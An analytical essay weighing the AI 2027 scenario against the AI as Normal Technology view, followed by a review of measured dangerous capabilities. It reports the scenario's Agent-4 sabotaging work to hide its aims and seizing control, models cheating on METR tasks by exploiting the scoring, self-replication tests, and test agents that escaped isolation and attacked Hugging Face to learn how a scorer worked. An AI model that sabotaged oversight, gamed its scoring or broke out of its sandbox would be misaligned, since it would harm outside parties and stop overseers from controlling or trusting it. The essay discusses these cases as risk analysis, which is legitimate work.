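Even an AI that had automated its own development would start out as software in a datacentre, dependent on people for chips, electricity and permission to act. Some sceptics doubt that intelligence alone would give it much more power than that. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which automated AI research leads to control of the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked.

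### From automated research to control of the world

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month what might happen at a fictional company, OpenBrain. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Boxes on the AI Futures Project's web page for the story explain the numbers behind it.

1. *Early 2026.* OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 for research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI.
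2. *March 2027.* Agent-3 can do any coding that the company's best engineer can do. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, and its algorithms improve four times as fast.
3. *September 2027.* Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.
4. *Autumn 2027.* OpenBrain has let Agent-4 run much of its daily business, including its cybersecurity. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work that might expose its aims, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.
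5. *The race ending.* OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the American government comes to rely on the successor's advice. America and China let their AIs build robot factories, partly for military reasons. The two countries' AIs then arrange a treaty that puts a single system in charge, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The group also wrote an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

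In the race ending of AI 2027, the AIs take very little by force until the last step. People give them authority because the AIs are useful and because a rival might otherwise get ahead. The scenario therefore depends on how people would behave as well as on how capable AI becomes.

### Capability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call "intelligence" a slippery concept and replace it with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is "the ability to modify one's environment". They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely but deny that power has to rise with it.

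Their main reason is that people also become more powerful when they get better tools. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to change the planet's climate. By their ancestors' standards, they are superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI should be compared with people who have the help of AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people.

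A simple argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that a person working with an AI can always follow its advice, so the pair should do at least as well as the AI alone. But a person who always follows the advice is no longer in control, and one who stops to check it loses time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. They think few real tasks are like chess, because few depend on fast reactions or long calculations. In *AI 2027*, most research has become like chess, and people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. The argument also assumes that the AI honestly gives its best advice, which Agent-4 does not do.

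Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that organisations can decide how much authority to give an AI. They list methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and "least privilege", the rule that each user gets access only to what the job requires. In AI 2027, OpenBrain breaks that rule when it puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless companies to lose out in the market, and they cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

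This evidence is good for failures that people can see, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, but an AI that hides its aims would appear to work very well. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is reasonable in an essay of limited length, but it leaves out the main reason the characters in *AI 2027* hand over power.

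### What intelligence cannot buy

Some obstacles would remain however clever a system was.

The clearest case is a chaotic system, in which small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would then extend useful forecasts by about 20 days, because the errors would have to double about ten times to reach their old size. Better reasoning from the old measurements would help much less. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many social questions have a similar "irreducible error", and that people are already near the limit. However, a system can often control what it can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, by measuring the temperature and reacting to it.

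Experiments also take time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades. Mistakes on the road, unlike mistakes in a practice game, can kill people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow progress in drug testing and economic policy, where the experiments involve people. In 2022, Pinker made much the same point about the pace of science.

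Returns to intelligence can also diminish, sometimes to nothing. In noughts and crosses, any careful player can force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. *AI 2027* gives a less extreme example. It estimates that the Agent-3 copies of March 2027 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI help, because research needs more than code.

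Finally, many projects need other people's cooperation. An AI might find better treatments in patients' records, but hospitals would have to share the records, and privacy law may forbid that. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unrecorded, so an AI can learn it only by working there. Persuasion might remove some of these obstacles, which is one reason both camps care how persuasive AI can become.

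### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei accepted nearly all of these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, as an economist asks what one more worker or machine would add. The limits he listed include slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He still predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

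He argued that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of them earlier. Researchers had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Much of that delay was because nobody had thought of the idea, and better thinkers could have thought of it sooner.

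The prediction implies roughly a tenfold acceleration. If progress were one long chain of steps, this would be possible only if at most a tenth of the time went to waiting that no amount of intelligence can shorten. Drug development alone seems to break this condition. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those go to unavoidable trials, perfect thinking would cut the total only to six years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

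But researchers can run many projects at once. If work on a thousand drugs starts together and each takes six years, all of them are ready after six years. A field can therefore produce a century's worth of treatments in a decade, even though no single treatment arrives much sooner. This doesn't work when each discovery depends on the results of the last.

Amodei also thought that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. But a strong effect doesn't speed up a trial if the disease develops slowly. To find out whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's over five years, researchers have to wait five years, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

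His forecast may be too optimistic about medicine, but it shows that the limits do not settle the dispute, because someone can accept all of them and still expect changes large enough to upset the balance of power between countries. In *AI 2027*, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyber attack.

### Copies, apes and a single success

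Proponents have other replies to the claim that intelligence gives only limited power. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that adoption will be slow, that progress has strict speed limits and that people can control AI without first aligning its aims with their own.

One reply is that comparing an AI with a single clever person is misleading, because many copies of an AI can work at once. By June 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain needs only 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. Even a thousand copies of an earlier model can search a thousand networks for weaknesses at the same time, faster than the defenders can respond. The argument is strong for work that divides easily but weaker for experiments. In the scenario itself, a shortage of compute for experiments holds Agent-4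 back.

Another reply is the comparison with other apes, whose survival now depends on humans. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer, much as Hanson did in 2008, that humans' power comes from accumulated technology. Both sides seem partly right. Chimpanzees had just as long to accumulate technology and accumulated very little, so the difference in brains was necessary, but humans with modern brains also spent tens of thousands of years with little power over the world. The important question for AI is how long the accumulation would take a second time. An AI could start with everything people have written down, but it would lack their unwritten knowledge and would need factories and laboratories that belong to somebody else.

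Proponents also point out that a catastrophe requires much less than omnipotence. An attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. Someone who releases a pathogen doesn't need to forecast the next decade or get a regulator's approval. In the AI 2027 scenario, outside evaluators find in July 2027 that a cheap version of Agent-3 can guide amateurs through the design of a biological weapon. The attacker would still need materials and laboratory work, but such limits restrain a cure more than an attack, because a cure has to work safely in nearly everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to protect against such risks through resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source.

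### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that researchers can partly test. They wrote that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought human performance at both tasks was close to the best possible.

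The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

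The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control chat, and AI moved it further. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, and also tested an AI that had to write at human length and speed.

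| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. False claims moved people about as much as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

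These results don't meet the terms of the prediction, because changing an answer about policy is not an action and requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment came closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

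Donating £1 is an action that costs the donor money, but it is a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest. They had already dismissed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily, and £1 is a smaller sacrifice. Their prediction has therefore not been refuted. It may remain unrefuted for a long time, because no ethics committee would let researchers test whether an AI can persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

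The experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that human limits on speed are irrelevant in most areas, but speed seems to account for most of the AI's advantage in text-based persuasion. They had also supposed that trained people were near the limit of persuasion, yet none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably matched the AI. However, they were unsure how much allowance to make for people's limited patience, which leaves them one possible defence.

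The humans also lacked the simple tools that the prediction allows. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. A debater who could paste in prepared paragraphs might close much of any gap caused by speed.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes. An AI trying to win over a president would have to hold his attention for longer than that, though one that advised him every day, as in *AI 2027*, would not need to do it in a single conversation.

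### The Metaculus Cup

AI has improved at forecasting faster than forecasters expected. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. It also reports a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the people with the best records, on a changing set of questions.

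This does not yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting geopolitics. The cup covered a wide range of events, including the regulation of datacentres, and did not pit AI against such teams on geopolitics. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, a rival of the winning firms, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He also explains that "parity" in the July analysis means that the scores were statistically indistinguishable. The July result is therefore a tie, which is consistent with the prediction.

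Their theory even implies a tie. If people already know nearly everything that anyone can know about the next election, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. If AI pulls well ahead over the next year or two on questions about elections and wars, the theory will be wrong. That is quite possible, given the reason Telling the Future offers for AI's progress, which is that an AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Human forecasters rely on judgement partly because they lack time for such work, so their scores may reflect a shortage of time more than a limit on what anyone can know.

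Success at betting could be evidence that AI has already gone further, since a market price combines the opinions of many people, but it could also be luck. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. At fair odds, a gambler with no skill has up to about a 1 in 54,000 chance of multiplying his money that much. Prediction markets have millions of users, so a few could do it by luck, and newspapers would write about those few. The $100,000 portfolio of FutureSearch, another firm, has grown by 6% since June, which is probably more typical.

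AI also seems to be weaker at conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. These forecasts would give it the most power, because anyone who wants to change the world needs to know what their actions would lead to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts think it is still behind the best human forecasters.

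### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests mainly on how slowly technology spreads. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adoption, when people change how they work. Electric power stations existed for nearly 40 years before electricity clearly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

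"AI as Normal Technology" finds even longer delays in adoption where mistakes are dangerous. Among about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, most rely on methods that are decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the developer's tests but later missed two-thirds of cases. The developer had let it use antibiotic prescriptions as an input, so it could flag cases that doctors had already begun treating.

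Their figures for AI are less decisive. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, though Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for more hours. The figures show that having access to AI is different from relying on it, but they are more than two years old and describe chatbots, not agents that work alone for hours. Some later adoption has been very fast, such as OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents in 2026.

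AI researchers are not typical workers, but they are the ones who matter in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and the Department of Defense is slow to adopt even the earlier ones. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment or explosive growth, but a much weaker reason to doubt this scenario, which only requires one company and one government to trust the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but deployment includes an AI company's internal use of its own model, for example to run the company's security.

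### How AI 2027 has done so far

The scenario's title has misled many people about what its authors expected. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of them, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By publication, 2027 was the single most likely year, but the authors' medians were later. The web page has included a note about this since November 2025.

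Within about seven months, those medians had moved two to four years later. For AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well and more cheaply, Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to 2030, Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. The three forecasters deserve credit for publishing the changes, but shifts this large in so short a time show that the earlier dates were never very firm.

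In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated very roughly that measurable progress had been 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, while most of its descriptions of AI were on schedule. At that rate, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive around March 2028. They were assessing their own predictions, although the 65% estimate does not look especially generous.

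Later evidence looks better for *AI 2027*. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, and METR's figures imply about 1.2 times without AI's extra help. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, then AI had doubled the speed at which Anthropic's algorithms improved. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that level with the last version of Agent-1, before Agent-2 triples the speed in January 2027. METR's range allowed anything from about 1.4 to 2.8 times, so this is a rough match at best. Agent-1 also struggles in early 2026 with video games it has not played before, and in March of that year the best real model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

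All of this concerns capability. The scenario's claims about power, such as a government depending on an AI's advice, are mostly about late 2027 and afterwards, and AI 2027 warns that its forecasts for the period after 2026 have much weaker support. A good record of predicting how quickly models improve is only slight evidence that the scenario is right about whether people would hand control to them.

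### Where the two camps agree

At a workshop in July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements between the two camps about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they describe as something like "humans in the cloud". They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

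The two camps' shared forecasts allowed for both very high test scores and very uneven ability. They thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would have been much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They were probably too cautious in expecting that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year of their statement, an unaided run of GPT-5.4 Pro had produced the first proof of a publishable theorem, though this counts as new science only if mathematics is a science.

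In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all and their framework will have failed. The *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts all fall within that decade. A new model that is weaker or stronger than expected is much weaker evidence. On their blog, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that this was a poor reason to adopt their view.

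AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a company could build it in a datacentre once AI has automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long use in the world, in one industry after another, at a pace that people and institutions set. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI could become that capable only where people had already worked with it for years and had time to see how it fails. We can't tell from the mathematical results of 2026 which side is right, because mathematics is one of the few fields in which a datacentre contains nearly everything a researcher needs.

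## Measured dangerous capability: long tasks, cyber attacks and biology

Researchers can test some of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous, though nobody can yet test whether a government would hand control to one. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm if someone used it or left it unchecked, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. General progress is a reasonable guide to danger if these abilities have risen along with general test scores. If they have lagged behind, people may have more time than the scores suggest.

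### How METR measures the length of a task

Most ways of causing serious harm take many steps, so a model's danger depends partly on how long a task it can finish without help. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents seemed to fail mainly because they could not string enough actions together, and less because they lacked the skill for any single step. METR therefore proposed measuring a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

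1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, which mostly involve software, and METR records how long they take. It estimates the time for tasks that nobody has completed.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form *p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The hours measure how hard a task is for people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

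The first five rows below come from the table METR (2026) published in January. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
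| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

Sixteen hours is about 270 times as long as 3.5 minutes, or eight doublings in roughly three years. The doubling time has also shortened. METR found it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

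Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, which is 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a month. That would take about 14 months if it doubles every four months, and about 24 if it doubles every seven. Counting from early 2026, a model would then complete month-long software tasks half the time by spring 2027 or early 2028. At METR's fastest rate, one doubling every 89 days, it would take about ten months.

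The result depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by about five months on the four-month doubling trend and eight on the seven-month one.

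ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong.

### The 50% bar and the shortage of long tasks

A 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, and Mythos Preview's was about four hours. If we take its 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, a curve with *b* = 1 passes through both results.

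| Human time for the task | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours | 9% |

A company that wants 99% reliability could therefore trust this model only with tasks of about ten minutes. But the reliability needed depends on the purpose. An attacker who can try again without penalty may need only a 9% success rate, since 20 independent attempts would give about an 84% chance of at least one success. The real chance is lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason and a failed attack may alert the defenders.

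METR has very little data on long tasks. Of its 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Cotra therefore did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks.

The measure can be very unreliable in this range. METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The uncertainty about this one model is therefore a factor of about 25, or 4.6 doublings, which is more than the 3.4 doublings in the forecast's extrapolation from 16 hours to a working month.

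Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress after GPT-4 less impressive. The same doesn't apply to the progress of 2025, which took models from one hour to more than five, a range in which longer tasks were harder for AI.

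### From software tests to ordinary work

METR's measure has become one of the main pieces of evidence cited for expecting very capable AI soon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to such AI. But a trend in software tasks, which a program can check, predicts other abilities only if those abilities improve too.

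METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR posted on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

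Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the benchmark trend with records of how well AI does real research tasks inside two companies. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he puts the horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tasks and the Epoch Capabilities Index were 41 and 33 times longer. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Naam points out that this explains only part of the gap.

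He also argues that real horizons have grown far more slowly than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that success rates on long research tasks at least doubled between March and October, which at first seems to contradict him. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates helps explain the disagreement.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
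| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough because each curve passes through only two points, for tasks assumed to take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. But if the curves are roughly right, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly moved. OpenAI's agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. Naam is right that this is a poor basis for predicting that AI will soon work unsupervised, but the 50% horizon matters more to someone who worries about occasional successes at difficult tasks.

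The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run its models. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of the six have the highest scores on its index.

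### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The software tasks closest to danger are in cybersecurity, where many of the same skills are used to attack and defend networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from the leading companies, has built a simulated company network to measure these skills. A full attack takes 32 steps, from a first look at the network to complete control of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

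In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

A small improvement in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing an attack this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attack, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish about 3% of the time. A model with a 96% chance would finish about 27% of the time, close to Mythos Preview's result, and one with a 99% chance would finish about 72% of the time.

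The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no staff watching for intruders and no active defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result shows that a model could carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but not whether it could defeat a competent security team. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, though small organisations often take months to install available fixes.

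The institute also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the strongest models it tested that spring were ahead of even the faster trend. METR's rates for software in general are similar, so there is little sign that cyber ability has lagged behind general capability.

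### Copying itself to other computers

A model that could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to shut down, and forecasters have treated this ability as an important warning sign. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on separate parts of this task, such as obtaining access to computing power. It reported that the best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

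This is a large rise, but the institute tested the parts in simplified conditions and thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. In a real attempt, the model would have to complete all the parts in sequence, stay unnoticed and keep paying for its computers. With five independent stages and a 60% chance of success at each, the whole attempt would work only about 8% of the time. But raising the chance at each stage to 90% would raise the total to 59%, so a low success rate for the whole job in 2025 is weak evidence of how long it will stay low.

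The tests measured what models could do when asked, and nobody had seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously. The lack of spontaneous attempts would not stop someone who wanted to spread such a system deliberately.

### The biology trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the best experiment so far on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Both groups had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks, including a core sequence that resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

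Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%).

The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. Many people had feared or assumed a large effect because language models did well on written biology questions, but the trial shows how unreliable that inference can be. Someone who knows the correct procedure may still lack the manual skill to carry it out or the experience to recognise that a culture has gone wrong.

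But nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups of about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. An improvement of six points would nearly double the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence slightly favours some benefit from AI, but is compatible with no effect or with AI making success less likely.

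The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The best time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about two hours in mid-2025 to at least 16 hours by spring 2026. The 2026 models might give much more help in a laboratory if that help depends on the same ability, but hardly any more if the main obstacle is practical skill. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and the 2025 result doesn't show whether they are dangerous.

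It also provides little evidence about people who already have training. A model might be useless to a beginner who can't keep cells alive but save a trained biologist weeks of reading and failed experiments. Experts would be a smaller but more dangerous group of users.

Biologists often go further and doubt that AI could design a virus able to kill nearly everyone, however intelligent it was, because the necessary biological data don't exist. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, urges readers not to listen to them. He argues that experts wrongly assume that what is hard for people must also be hard for AI, the same mistake forecasters made about mathematics.

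Smith is right that experts have often underestimated AI in their own field, but his examples are not very similar to this case. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and a mathematical system can check its own answers. No comparable record exists of how untested viruses would behave in people, and only experiments can create one. Past underestimates of AI don't answer the biologists' argument, which is about this missing information. Their argument is also about extinction, and it is less reassuring about smaller catastrophes, because a virus could cause a terrible pandemic without being new or killing everyone.

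### The Hugging Face incident

Before July 2026, most evidence about dangerous capability came from tests that could not hurt anyone outside the laboratory. That month, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyber attacks. It had switched off their usual safety controls, and each agent was supposed to work alone on its own problem inside a closed environment. Hundreds of them got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

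METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Although the agents were supposed to be isolated, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and there is no sign that they were pursuing any goal beyond a good score.

Proponents find the incident alarming partly because its aim was modest. If agents will break into a company for a test, more capable agents might do something much worse for an equally trivial reason. Noahpinion reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace of development, he gave the incident as one of two reasons for his increased worry, along with recursive self-improvement. The newsletter Big Technology, which regards estimates of the probability of extinction as guesswork, still calls the attack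 a glimpse of what many people in the industry fear.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford (not the Kaplan of the scaling laws), thinks this reading comes from science fiction. He has argued that AI may already have reached something like AGI, but he considers human extinction from AI about as likely as an alien invasion. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he blamed the incident on "incompetence and negligence".

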